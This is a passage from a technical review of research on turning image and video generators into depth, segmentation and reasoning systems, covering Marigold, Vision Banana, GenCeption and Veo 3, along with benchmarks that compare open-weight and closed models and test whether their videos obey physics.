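| Are they parts of one half-hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

The near-perfect scores for distance are less impressive than they look, because Zhan and colleagues kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and every network did well on those. The test for perpendicular planes distinguishes the networks better, and Stable Diffusion has a clear lead on it.

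The other columns show that learning to generate images is evidently not the only way to acquire this knowledge. DINOv2 doesn't generate images, yet it roughly equals Stable Diffusion on most rows. Learning to generate doesn't guarantee the knowledge either, since VQGAN is a generator and came last on every question. However, VQGAN learned from ImageNet, a far smaller collection than Stable Diffusion's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of data.

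The best noise level also varied with the question. For materials it was step 20 out of 1,000, where the picture is almost clean, and for shared planes it was step 360. This is consistent with noise destroying fine texture before large shapes.

### Marigold: a depth map as a picture

Probes produce coarse maps, but a robot or a film editor needs a distance for every pixel. In *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to generate depth maps as images. They called the resulting system Marigold.

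They first rescaled each depth map $d$ to the range of values that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder expects:

$$\tilde d = 2\left(\frac{d-d_2}{d_{98}-d_2}-\frac12\right),$$

where $d_2$ and $d_{98}$ are the depths below which 2 and 98 per cent of the pixels fall. Copied into the three colour channels, the result is a grey image, and the unmodified autoencoder could compress and restore it with negligible error. The U-Net then received two latents together, a clean one of the photograph and a noisy one of the depth map, and learned to remove the noise from the depth map. To fit the doubled input, the team duplicated the weights of the first layer and halved them, so that training began close to the original network.

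Marigold learned from about 74,000 computer-rendered images of rooms and streets. A renderer gives an exact depth at every pixel, while real depth sensors leave gaps and make errors, for example where a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface. Training took about two and a half days on one consumer graphics card.

Two measures recur in all the depth results that follow. If $d_i$ is the true depth at pixel $i$, $a_i$ the estimate and $M$ the number of pixels, the absolute relative error is

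$$\text{AbsRel}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|a_i-d_i|}{d_i},$$

and $\delta_1$ is the share of pixels for which the larger of $a_i/d_i$ and $d_i/a_i$ is below 1.25. Suppose a wall is 4 metres away. An estimate of 4.4 metres has a relative error of 0.1 and counts as correct under $\delta_1$. An estimate of 5.2 metres has an error of 0.3 and doesn't.

Marigold's raw depth maps have no units. Before scoring them, Ke and colleagues scaled and shifted each map to fit the true depths as closely as possible, which is standard for this kind of estimator. The scores therefore measure how well Marigold captures the shape of the scene, but not its overall scale, which is taken from the true depths.

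On indoor photographs from the NYUv2 dataset, Marigold's average relative depth error (AbsRel) was 0.055, compared with 0.069 for the best of six earlier methods. On KITTI, a set of street scenes measured by laser, it was 0.099, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. Marigold was trained without any real depth measurements, while some of the earlier methods were trained on more than a million. It did badly on DIODE, one of the five datasets, with an error of 0.308 compared with 0.182 for the best earlier method. It was also slow, because each prediction combined ten runs of 50 steps. Using a single run raised the NYUv2 error to 0.060.

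Stable Diffusion's knowledge made the fine-tuning quick, but the choice of synthetic data still mattered a great deal. In a separate test on other NYUv2 photographs, a version trained only on the street scenes had an error of 0.139, while one trained only on the more varied and realistic rooms had an error of 0.057.

### Vision Banana: answers encoded as colours

Marigold can no longer generate images on request. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that kept this ability and also followed written instructions for new tasks. They made Vision Banana by continuing to train Nano Banana Pro, a closed Google image generator, on its original data with a small proportion of vision tasks mixed in. Vision Banana is also closed, so its scores are evidence only about this kind of model.

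Earlier generators could already draw images that looked like segmentations or depth maps, but nobody could reliably convert those images back into numbers. Gabeur and colleagues therefore trained the model to use exact colour codes.

For segmentation, the prompt assigns a colour to each category, such as pure yellow for skateboards. A simple program then matches each pixel of the generated picture to the category with the nearest colour. If the task is to separate members of one category, such as individual dogs, the number of colours needed isn't known in advance, so the model picks a different colour for each dog. A clustering program then recovers the separate masks.

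Depth takes more care, because distances have no upper limit and colour values do. The method first squeezes a distance $d$ in metres into the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(d)=1-\left(1-\frac{d}{\lambda c}\right)^{\lambda+1},\qquad \lambda=-3,\; c=\tfrac{10}{3}.$$

With those constants it simplifies to $f(d)=1-(1+d/10)^{-2}$. An object 1 metre away gets 0.17 and one 2 metres away gets 0.31, while the values for 50 and 51 metres differ by only about 0.001. Most of the precision goes to nearby objects, which a robot might need to grasp.

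The second step turns that number into a colour. If red, green and blue are the three directions of a cube, black and white sit at opposite corners, and $f(d)$ says how far to travel along a fixed route over the cube's edges from one to the other. An ordinary grey scale has only 256 levels, and a route over several edges has several times as many. To decode a picture, a program moves each pixel's colour to the nearest point on the route, reads off $f$, and computes

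$$d=10\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-f}}-1\right).$$

Unlike Marigold, Vision Banana gives distances in metres. It needs no information about the camera's lens. As an informal check, a team member used a phone to photograph a scene near the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto. The model estimated the distance to one point as 13.71 metres, while Google Maps gave 12.87 metres.

On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 categories, Vision Banana scored 69.9 per cent and SAM 3, Meta's specialised segmentation model, scored 65.2 per cent. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the categories. Both models were "zero-shot" only in the loose sense that they had trained on segmentation but not on Cityscapes. A specialist model trained on Cityscapes scored 84.2 per cent.

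For depth in metres, Vision Banana had an average $\delta_1$ of 0.929 on four datasets, against 0.918 for Depth Anything 3, a specialist that does use camera information. The average hides an even split:

| Dataset | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (indoor) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| KITTI (streets) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE (indoor part) | 0.917 | 0.838 |

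Most of Vision Banana's overall lead comes from the DIODE dataset. It averaged 0.882 over all six datasets that Gabeur and colleagues used, but scored 0.643 on nuScenes, a driving dataset where the specialist model UniK3D scored 0.840.

Segmentation shows a similar pattern. On SA-Co/Gold, which tests whether a model can segment every instance of a named thing, Vision Banana scored 47.5 and SAM 3 scored 54.1, though SAM 3 had been trained on the same kind of data. Most of the prompts name something that isn't in the picture. Vision Banana wasn't trained to return an empty mask, so a separate language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first checked whether the named thing was there.

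Gabeur and colleagues argue that the understanding was already there and that the extra training mainly taught the model an output format. The tuning changed little else, which supports their argument. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to its parent model's 53.5 per cent of the time when the pictures were made from text, and 47.8 per cent of the time when they were edited. However, other Google models had labelled the web images used for the segmentation training, so some of the skill may have come from them. Repeating the tuning with less data would help outsiders assess the argument, but they can't do this because the weights are closed.

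### GenCeption: the same idea with open weights

The best evidence about an open-weight model comes from GenCeption, which Wang and colleagues made by retraining Wan 2.1. It works on video, so its estimates have to stay consistent from one frame to the next.

In the notation used for Wan earlier, let $x$ be the input video, $y$ the correct answer drawn as a video, and $c$ a written instruction naming the task. GenCeption's estimate of the answer's latent, and the loss used to train it, are

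$$\hat z_y=-\,u_\theta\big(\mathcal{E}(x),\,c,\,t=0\big),\qquad L=\big\|\hat z_y-\mathcal{E}(y)\big\|^2 .$$

The network processes a clean latent in a single pass. The time step is fixed at 0, the value this paper uses for clean latents.

Under the same convention, Wan was pretrained to output the velocity $\epsilon-z$. The minus sign changes this to $z-\epsilon$, which gives the clean latent $z$ a positive sign. Wang and colleagues found that reversing the sign sped up training and improved the results.

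Every task that needs an answer for each pixel uses this formula. For depth, the team divided each map by the video's median depth and took the logarithm to fit the result into shades of grey. GenCeption, like Marigold, therefore gives relative distances rather than metres. Surface directions have three components, which fit into the red, green and blue channels. The camera's position and direction need six numbers per pixel, so the team fitted them into a single picture by putting the starting points of the light rays in the middle of the frame and their directions around the edge.

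The 15,000 training steps used mostly synthetic footage. The team animated 800 scanned human figures with 200 recorded movements, placed them in varied surroundings and rendered 7,500 videos. They added three public synthetic datasets for depth. Only one task, finding an object from a written description, used real footage.

#### Depth

The main competing models are built specifically for geometry. VGGT-Ω and D4RT reconstruct scenes from video, and Depth Anything 3 handles any number of views. The GenCeption rows below show versions trained only for depth.

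| System | Sintel AbsRel | Sintel δ₁ | KITTI AbsRel | KITTI δ₁ | ETH3D AbsRel | ETH3D δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCeption, 14 billion parameters | 0.130 | 0.845 | 0.048 | 0.983 | 0.037 | 0.988 |
| GenCeption, 1.3 billion | 0.167 | 0.769 | 0.060 | 0.973 | 0.056 | 0.976 |
| VGGT-Ω | 0.145 | 0.876 | 0.041 | 0.985 | 0.016 | 0.996 |
| D4RT | 0.148 | 0.803 | 0.055 | 0.979 | 0.045 | 0.970 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.201 | 0.721 | 0.059 | 0.966 | 0.028 | 0.988 |

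The large GenCeption has the lowest average error (AbsRel) on Sintel, a test made from an animated film, but VGGT-Ω gets more pixels roughly right (higher $\delta_1$). The two measures can rank models differently because AbsRel depends on the size of every error, while $\delta_1$ depends only on how many errors exceed the limit. VGGT-Ω apparently makes fewer errors above the limit, but the ones it makes are larger.

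On the two real-world benchmarks, VGGT-Ω is ahead on both measures, and its ETH3D error is less than half of GenCeption's. It may matter that GenCeption learned depth entirely from computer graphics and that its one win is on computer graphics. Even so, GenCeption's KITTI error is lower than those of D4RT and Depth Anything 3, two strong recent systems. DICEPTION, an earlier multi-task vision model built on Stable Diffusion 3, had an error of 0.145 on KITTI and 0.500 on Sintel.

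Wang and colleagues stress how little data this took. GenCeption's depth training used 1.23 million frames, and VGGT-Ω's used around 600 million. The comparison leaves out Wan's own pretraining, but someone who downloads Wan pays only for the conversion. (On equal fine-tuning data, Wan also did better than video networks with other kinds of pretraining.)

#### Finding what a sentence describes

In referring segmentation, the user describes something in words and the model marks it throughout the video. The score, J&F, is the average of J and F. J measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions as intersection over union, and F measures how accurately the predicted outline follows the true one.

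GenCeption does best on MeViS, where descriptions often depend on how things move. The version trained for this task scored 70.0. ReferEverything, itself a converted version of the large Wan model, was second with 60.3. SAM 3 scored 38.3, or 57.5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash helping to interpret the sentence.

Some of that margin probably comes from training on MeViS. Wang and colleagues list it among their training datasets, although they also write that they used none of the benchmarks' own training sets. Ref-DAVIS is a cleaner test because it isn't on the list. GenCeption led there too, but only by 76.4 to 75.1 over VoCap, a specialist model.

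#### One model for several tasks

The figures so far come from copies trained for one task each. Wang and colleagues also trained a single model on several tasks, and the user picks the task by changing the instruction. This model's depth error on Sintel was 0.156, compared with 0.130 for the depth-only copy, and was higher than that of both VGGT-Ω and D4RT. Its KITTI score was the same as the depth-only copy's. It was better than the single-task copies at separating people from their backgrounds, but scored lower on referring segmentation by about a point or less.

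To predict the positions of body joints as coordinates rather than as video, the team had to add inputs to the network that had no counterpart in Wan's pretraining. When trained on this task alone, the model was slightly more accurate than the specialists, with an average error of 71.8 millimetres against 72.6 for the best of them. When it was trained on other tasks at the same time, it became much less accurate on joints, and its results on other tasks got worse too. Wan's abilities seem to transfer best when the answer can take the form of a video.

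GenCeption can also handle crowds, animals and robots, although the team's own training footage showed one person at a time. It picks out details as fine as a cat's whiskers. Wang and colleagues show this in pictures but don't report scores for it, so it's hard to say how often the model fails.

Sminchisescu, one of the team, describes GenCeption as "initial empirical support" for using video generators in this way, and argues that sharing one network among many tasks doesn't amount to having a model of the world. The outputs for different tasks also have to agree with one another. One could test that by calculating the direction each surface faces from GenCeption's depth map and comparing it with the direction GenCeption predicts directly. The benchmarks score each task separately, so a model could do well on all of them and still produce inconsistent outputs.

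#### Running cost

On one of Google's v6e chips, the 14-billion-parameter version takes 10.03 seconds to process 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels and needs 42.8 gigabytes of memory. That is 8 frames a second, a third of the training clips' frame rate. The smaller version processes 13.6 frames a second and needs 15.3 gigabytes. Neither can keep up with live video at full frame rate on a single chip, but both could process recorded footage or a live feed with most of its frames dropped.

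The transformer takes about half of the large model's running time. Most of the rest goes to compressing the video and decoding the answer, so a smaller transformer alone can't make the system fast. The language network that encodes the instruction takes up 10 gigabytes of memory, and users short of it can move the network off the chip, which slows the system somewhat.

### A week on one graphics card

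GenCeption's training needed 256 chips. Two months later, *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026) converted an open-weight model into a depth estimator in less than a week on a single 32-gigabyte graphics card. It started from Qwen-Image-Edit, which edits existing pictures. Turning a photograph into a depth map is more like editing a picture than generating one from a text prompt.

Storing the original weights at 4 bits each and training only LoRA's added matrices saved memory. Like GenCeption, the model uses one pass instead of the usual series of steps. Like the first Marigold, it was trained on about 74,000 images from the same two sources.

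They also dealt with an old weakness of such estimators, which tend to blur the edges of thin things like hair and leaves. Even rendered training data are unreliable there, because the renderer gives a pixel on the edge of a hair the depth of either the hair or the wall behind it, nearly at random. A loss that compares pixel with pixel penalizes the network for failing to reproduce that randomness. The new loss divides the picture into blocks of 5 by 5 pixels and compares the 25 predicted depths in each block with the 25 true ones, ignoring their order. This cut the error at object edges by about a fifth and left the overall depth scores almost unchanged.

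Marigold V2's AbsRel is 0.036 on NYUv2, 0.054 on KITTI and 0.028 on ETH3D, down from the original Marigold's 0.055, 0.099 and 0.065. The new model narrowly beats π³, a specialist trained on more than 9 million images, on KITTI and ETH3D, but trails it on NYUv2 and DIODE. These scores can't be compared with GenCeption's, because the two papers use different test protocols and Marigold V2 takes single images. Marigold V2 needs 1.9 seconds and 16.9 gigabytes of memory to process a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image.

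Part of the training compared the network's activations with features from DINOv3, which isn't a generator, so the knowledge of depth could have come from there. Pavlovic and colleagues trained versions with and without this help. It made a clear difference after 30,000 steps, but after 160,000 the scores were almost the same.

Pavlovic and colleagues also applied their losses to two other open-weight generators. The average AbsRel over five datasets was 0.071 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.048 with FLUX.2 klein and 0.041 with Qwen-Image-Edit. They credit their gains to the recipe and not to the choice of generator. This holds for edge sharpness, which improved with all three, but overall depth accuracy depended more on the generator. The new loss changed the average AbsRel by at most 0.004, while replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Qwen-Image-Edit changed it by 0.030. The newer generators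 differ in size, training data and image quality, so we can't tell from this test which of these made the difference. The results do suggest that applying a published recipe to a better generator can produce a better depth estimator, even if the generator's developer never considered depth.

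## What can video generators solve from a prompt alone?

All the depth estimators in the previous section came from retraining a generator. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, instead prompted Veo 3, Google's closed video generator, without retraining it. They gave it a picture and a text description of what should happen next, then checked whether the eight-second clip contained the answer. The team worked at Google DeepMind but used the public API, so outsiders could run the same tests.

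The Veo 3 study covered 18,384 videos: 744 from a broad survey of 62 tasks and 17,640 from quantitative tests of seven tasks. Most of these tests also included the older Veo 2. The results are zero-shot in the strict sense that nobody adapted Veo 3 to the tasks, but its training footage may have included similar material, such as animated puzzles.

### What the Veo 3 study found

The survey team made twelve videos for each task and judged for themselves how many solved it. They took any success as a sign that the model could do the task, and a rate near 100 per cent as a sign that it could do so reliably. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve videos and outlined edges in eleven. It coloured in separate objects in four and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. Most tasks used one or two starting pictures, so these rates mainly show how consistent the model was on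 those pictures.

The rates also depend on what counts as success. Someone used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in eleven of twelve videos, but only one video showed them doing it without passing through the glass.

The measured tests used more pictures and usually ten attempts at each. Veo 3 tends to keep animating a scene after it has finished the task, so where possible the team scored both the last frame and the best frame. The best frame shows how close the model came to solving the task, but picking it out requires knowing the answer.

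For edge detection, the prompt asked Veo 3 to turn the edges in 50 photographs into black outlines and fade out everything else. Let $P$ be the share of drawn edge pixels that are correct and $R$ the share of true edge pixels that the model drew. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Veo 3's best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialised edge detector. Veo 3 lost some points for outlining leaves and tyre treads that the people who labelled the photographs had left out.

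For segmentation, the team chose 50 easy photographs containing one to three large objects and asked Veo 3 to fill each object with a different flat colour. Its mean intersection over union was 0.74 for the best frame in ten attempts, about the same as Google's image generator Nano Banana (0.73) but below SAM 2, a specialised segmentation model. The scoring was lenient because it paired each real object with whichever coloured region overlapped it most and ignored any extra regions. Asking for a white background instead of a green one lowered the score to 0.66. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect this is because green screens are common in video.

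In another test, the model had to line up between one and nine animals on a white background, and a program counted them. For 93 per cent of pictures, at least one of ten videos showed the right number. Ten random guesses would include the right number $1-(8/9)^{10}\approx 69$ per cent of the time, so the model beat chance by only about 24 percentage points. In the image-editing test, three people rated edits to 30 pictures. Veo 3 preserved details and textures well but sometimes moved the camera or made people move.

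In the maze test, Veo had to generate a video of a red circle sliding to a green one without crossing a wall, and a program checked every frame for illegal moves. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of 5×5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10), and Veo 2 solved 14 per cent. Nano Banana, which draws the whole path at once, did at least as well as Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text characters, but did worse than Veo 3 on 9×9 mazes and generally did poorly on mazes shown as pictures.

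Veo 3 failed in a different way on visual analogies, which show one object before and after a change and require the model to apply the same change to another object. It could often do this for changes in colour and size, but it scored below the one-in-three chance level on reflections and rotations. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts made those results worse, because Veo 3 consistently turned objects about the wrong axis.

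Veo 3 also failed to draw depth maps. It could separate foreground from background but couldn't shade the distances in between. Veo 3 may still have information about depth, since other generators produce accurate depth maps after retraining.

### Wording and the hidden prompt rewriter

Wording mattered most in the symmetry test. The model received a grid with a pattern on its left half and had to mirror it on the right without getting any cell wrong. The team tried ten prompts. An instruction to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis, leaving the existing colours alone, worked on 68 per cent of random patterns, while a request for a smooth, realistic animation that completed the pattern worked on 4 per cent. For recognisable shapes such as letters, the best and worst prompts were 40 percentage points apart.

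Part of the 64-point gap comes from ambiguity, because the worst prompt didn't mention symmetry. But the model still scored only 8 per cent with a prompt that explained the symmetry and addressed it as a "master symmetry solver". Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat all their scores as lower bounds on what the model can do.

API users don't fully control the wording of the prompt, because a language model rewrites it before it reaches the video generator. The team could only test the two together. Veo 3 filled in a small Sudoku correctly in eight of twelve videos, but the team thinks the language model probably supplied the answer.

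To test whether a language model was supplying the answers in three other tasks, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures from each: steering a robot to a target, solving mazes and completing symmetrical patterns. It could not reliably solve them by itself, so it is unlikely that a language model worked out those answers and passed them to the generator. The rewriter may still have helped, because it can spell out the rules of a task that it can't solve. The check covered only a few of the tasks.

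In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to rewrite prompts. The model analyzes the starting picture, reasons in writing about the rules and the goal, and then produces a short, explicit prompt. This substantially improved the reasoning scores of several video generators without any change to the generators. A benchmark that compares a hosted model with a downloaded one may therefore be comparing a generator plus a language model with a generator alone.

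This problem remains even when every model is sent the same text. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific videos, used identical prompts but left each model on its default settings, which may include a prompt rewriter. With open weights, the tester can see and control the exact text that enters the network.

### How open-weight models compare

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an early follow-up to the Veo 3 study, also tested only closed models. It introduced MME-CoF, a set of 59 problems in 12 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each video from 0 to 4 on five measures, such as whether it follows the instruction and whether the picture stays stable. The best of the six models, OpenAI's Sora 2, averaged 1.72. The researchers concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

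Even these low scores can overstate a generator's ability, because a video can earn points without showing any attempt at the problem. Kling 1, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 2.43 for stability but 0.01 for following the instruction.

*OpenCoF* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later reported MME-CoF scores for open models. Wan 2.2 scored 1.00 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo scored 0.98, while Sora 2 scored 1.80.

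*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) replaces the AI grader with fixed rules. Its benchmark, VBVR-Bench, has 100 kinds of puzzle whose answers a program can check. In one, a dot in a maze must collect a key and take it to the door of the same colour. Moving through the maze earns 30 per cent of the marks, collecting the key 35, reaching the right door 25 and doing things in the right order 10. Because models can earn partial credit, a score of 0.37 doesn't mean that a model solved 37 per cent of the puzzles. People scored 0.974.

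A newer benchmark, introduced by He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, uses realistic pictures instead of simple diagrams. It has 27 tasks, such as untying a knot, and Gemini 3 Flash grades both how far the video gets and how often it breaks the rules. If a video breaks rule $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and there are $n$ rules, the score is

$$\text{score}=C\times\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{x_i+1},$$

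where $C$ measures how complete the solution is. A still image breaks few rules but scores badly because it completes nothing, and a video that reaches the goal by cheating loses marks for each violation.

| Model | Weights | VBVR-Bench (0–1) | MME-CoF (0–4) | VGI-Bench (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | closed | – | – | 51.0 |
| Sora 2 | closed | 0.546 | 1.80 | 36.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | closed | 0.480 | 1.53 (Veo 3.0) | 32.0 |
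| MiniMax-H3 | open | – | – | 44.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | open | 0.371 | 1.00 | 21.6 |
| LTX-2 | open | 0.313 | – | – |
| HunyuanVideo | open | 0.273 | 0.98 | 19.1 (version 1.5) |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | open | 0.273 | – | – |

The well-known open models trail Sora 2 and Veo on all three benchmarks, but MiniMax-H3 does not. In He et al.'s results, it beats every closed model except Seedance 2.0, although they write that commercial models consistently outperform open ones. On rule-based puzzles it comes first, scoring 50.6 to Seedance's 44.6, while Wan 2.2 scores 10.4 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 scores 8.9. Conclusions about open models based on tests of Wan 2.2 are therefore already out of date.

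He et al. found that abstract drawings caused more failures than realistic versions of the same tasks, especially for open models. VBVR-Bench uses simple computer-drawn scenes, so it may understate what open models can do. Task selection also affects VGI-Bench results, because the team kept a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample of it and at least one failed.

### How far training on reasoning videos helps

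Open weights also let people train a model on the kind of problem it fails. The VBVR project provides about a million program-generated example clips covering 100 kinds of puzzle. Its researchers used 500,000 of them to fine-tune Wan 2.2 with LoRA, without changing the model's architecture. Its score on VBVR-Bench rose from 0.371 to 0.685, above Sora 2's 0.546. LTX-2.3 scored 0.516 after the same fine-tuning, compared with 0.313 for LTX-2 without fine-tuning.

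Half of the benchmark's puzzles were of kinds that the training clips didn't include. On those, Wan's score rose from 0.329 to 0.610, and on the familiar kinds it rose from 0.412 to 0.760. Training on 200,000 clips had already produced an overall score of 0.689, and adding more clips didn't help.

Some of the improvement may come from better control rather than better reasoning. The untrained Wan often changed the background or the identity of objects, which spoils a puzzle even if the model has found the right move. After training, it was much better at changing only what the prompt asked for. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* calls this "controllability before reasoning". The trained model could also reach a correct answer by the wrong method. In one task, it was supposed to try pieces in a gap one by one, but it sometimes showed a plausible search that was unrelated to how it chose the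 piece.

Gains are smaller on benchmarks built separately from the training videos. Chen, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Wan 2.2 on 17,312 videos of chess, Sudoku, mazes, folding cubes and other tasks, then tested it on four existing benchmarks, including MME-CoF, which they had helped to design:

| Benchmark | Wan 2.2 | After fine-tuning | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-CoF | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
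| Gen-ViRe | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.560 |
| VIPER | 3.3 | 7.5 | 23.3 |
| RULER-Bench | 55.8 | 56.8 | – |

Adding extra learned inputs to help the network organise intermediate steps raised the first three scores a little further, to at most 1.35, 0.441 and 8.8.

The VBVR-trained Wan 2.2 shows the same pattern. It easily beat Sora 2 on VBVR-Bench but scored only 1.30 on MME-CoF, the same as the model trained on about a thirtieth as many videos. The MME-CoF score comes from *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026), which several of the VBVR researchers co-wrote. Fine-tuning on puzzles can put an open model ahead of the closed ones on similar puzzles, but the evidence doesn't show a comparable gain in general visual reasoning.

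### Chain of frames or chain of steps?

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that video models might similarly work through a problem one frame at a time, in a "chain of frames". But they had only finished videos as evidence, and a clip of a circle moving through a maze looks the same whether the model found the route frame by frame or chose it before any frame was clear.

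The way open video generators work is a reason to doubt the idea. Wan removes noise from all the frames together, so the last frame can influence the first at every denoising step. Wang, Cai and colleagues argue that the reasoning happens mainly over those steps, in a "chain of steps". They tested Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2.3, along with versions trained on the VBVR clips, but most of their results come from the VBVR-trained Wan 2.2.

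The researchers decoded the clean video implied by the model's prediction at each step to see how a solution formed. In a maze, the early predictions contained several faint routes at once, and all but one faded in later steps. When the model had to place a plant on a shelf, the plant first appeared to be heading for four different levels. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and found such overlapping candidates in 72 per cent.

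These pictures don't prove that the model is searching for a solution. Training rewards predicting the average of all the clean videos that fit the noisy one, so an uncertain model should produce overlapping candidates even if it never compares them. Wang, Cai and colleagues reply that the candidates are coherent attempts at the task, unlike ordinary blur, and that the VBVR-trained model produces more of them than general video generators do. But an average of several good solutions would also look coherent, and the second point means that the effect is weaker in generators as released.

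The experiments with added noise are better evidence. One version replaced every frame with random noise at a single denoising step, and the other replaced a single frame with noise at every step. Disrupting a step cut the VBVR-Bench score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while disrupting a frame lowered it much less.

This comparison is uneven, because wiping out the whole video at once would do harm under either theory. The single-frame result is more informative. If each frame depended on the one before it, a ruined frame should have spoiled every later frame, but the model could apparently fill the gap using the neighbouring frames.

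The team also found where in the network the model makes some decisions. They ran the model on two scenes with different arrangements of objects and swapped one layer's activations between the runs. At the first denoising step, swapping a layer between roughly the 15th and 35th of 40 could make the model pick out the other object. Averaging the first-step activations of layers 20 to 29 over three random starts raised the VBVR-Bench score from 0.685 to 0.716. With six starts, the score fell to 0.675, perhaps because averaging mixed conflicting solutions.

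The number of frames still affects the score. The generator scored 0.581 when the team turned it into an image editor with a single output frame, 0.663 with 17 frames, and 0.685 with its usual hundred or so. The team compares the frames to a scratchpad that holds information while the solution develops over the denoising steps. If that is right, the model needs a sequence of frames but doesn't solve the problem frame by frame.

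The number of denoising steps also matters for testing, because many people use distilled models, which produce a video in far fewer steps. Cutting the steps from 50 to 4 reduced the score to 0.605. A test of a distilled version, such as that of LTX-2 in *Sci-VBench*, may therefore underestimate what the original model can do.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can correct itself during denoising. Wang, Cai and colleagues show cases where the model starts with the wrong number of cubes and later fixes it. Another study, by He and colleagues, found that later steps mostly refined the early guess and did little to reliably correct mistakes. Both findings can be right if corrections happen but are uncommon.

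These experiments on the denoising process require access to the neural network, so nobody outside Google can repeat them on Veo 3. The chain of frames suggested for that model remains untested.

Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning*, tested what happens when a model has to work in frame order. They built two systems on the small version of Wan 2.2 and trained both on the same six kinds of puzzle, including mazes and the Tower of Hanoi. One generated the video strictly from start to finish, couldn't revise earlier frames, and solved 34 per cent of the puzzles. The other made a rough plan of the whole clip before filling in the detail, and solved 60 per cent.

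## Do video generators represent physics, and do their videos obey it?

Researchers have studied physics in video generators in two ways. Some compare generated videos with what happens in real or simulated scenes. Others probe the network's activations for quantities such as speed and gravity. Open-weight generators do badly on the video comparisons but much better on the activation probes.

### What the videos show

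In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2025), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional mechanics, where known equations determine how each clip should continue. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a failure to extrapolate. Even larger models got basic mechanics wrong outside the range of their training clips, and imitated the closest example they had seen. A model that had learned the law of motion could have applied it at any speed. Kang and colleagues trained their own models, so the finding is about learning physics from video, not about Wan or any other released generator.

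Physics-IQ compares the output of released video generators with footage of real experiments. Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 set-ups from three angles, performing each one twice. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), 38 of the set-ups involve solid objects, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. An image-to-video model receives a text prompt and the last frame before the event, such as a domino that has tipped but not yet touched the next one. A program then compares the five seconds of video the model generates with the real five seconds, measuring where, when and how much things move, and how far the pixels differ.

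Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited this benchmark. They found 69 unclear prompts among the 198 test videos, and 59 videos with movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. Their corrected version gives each generated video the score

$$s=\frac14\left[\min\!\Big(1,\frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}}\Big)+\sum_{M}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{v_M}{r_M}\Big)\right].$$

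Here $v_M$ measures the overlap between the generated video and the first real take, and $r_M$ measures the overlap between the two real takes. The sum covers three such measures. For the squared pixel difference (MSE), smaller is better, so that fraction is inverted. Comparing the model with a second real take is fair because no two splashes are identical. On a scale of 0 to 100, the second take would score 100.

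| Model | Weights | Overall score | Where things move | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | closed | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | open | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion) | open | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | open | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 | closed | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | closed | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

All six models fall far short of the accuracy of a second take of the same scene, and the open models are no worse than the closed ones. Every model is better at putting movement in the right place than at getting both the place and the timing right.

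Factors other than physics also affect the scores. Rewriting the prompts raised Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera stopped wandering, but lowered Wan 2.2 from 34.8 to 32.2. Wan 2.2's score on the original prompts would have tied Grok's best result. On the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. A hosted model's behaviour can evidently change under the same name, whereas anyone can rerun a test on downloaded weights.

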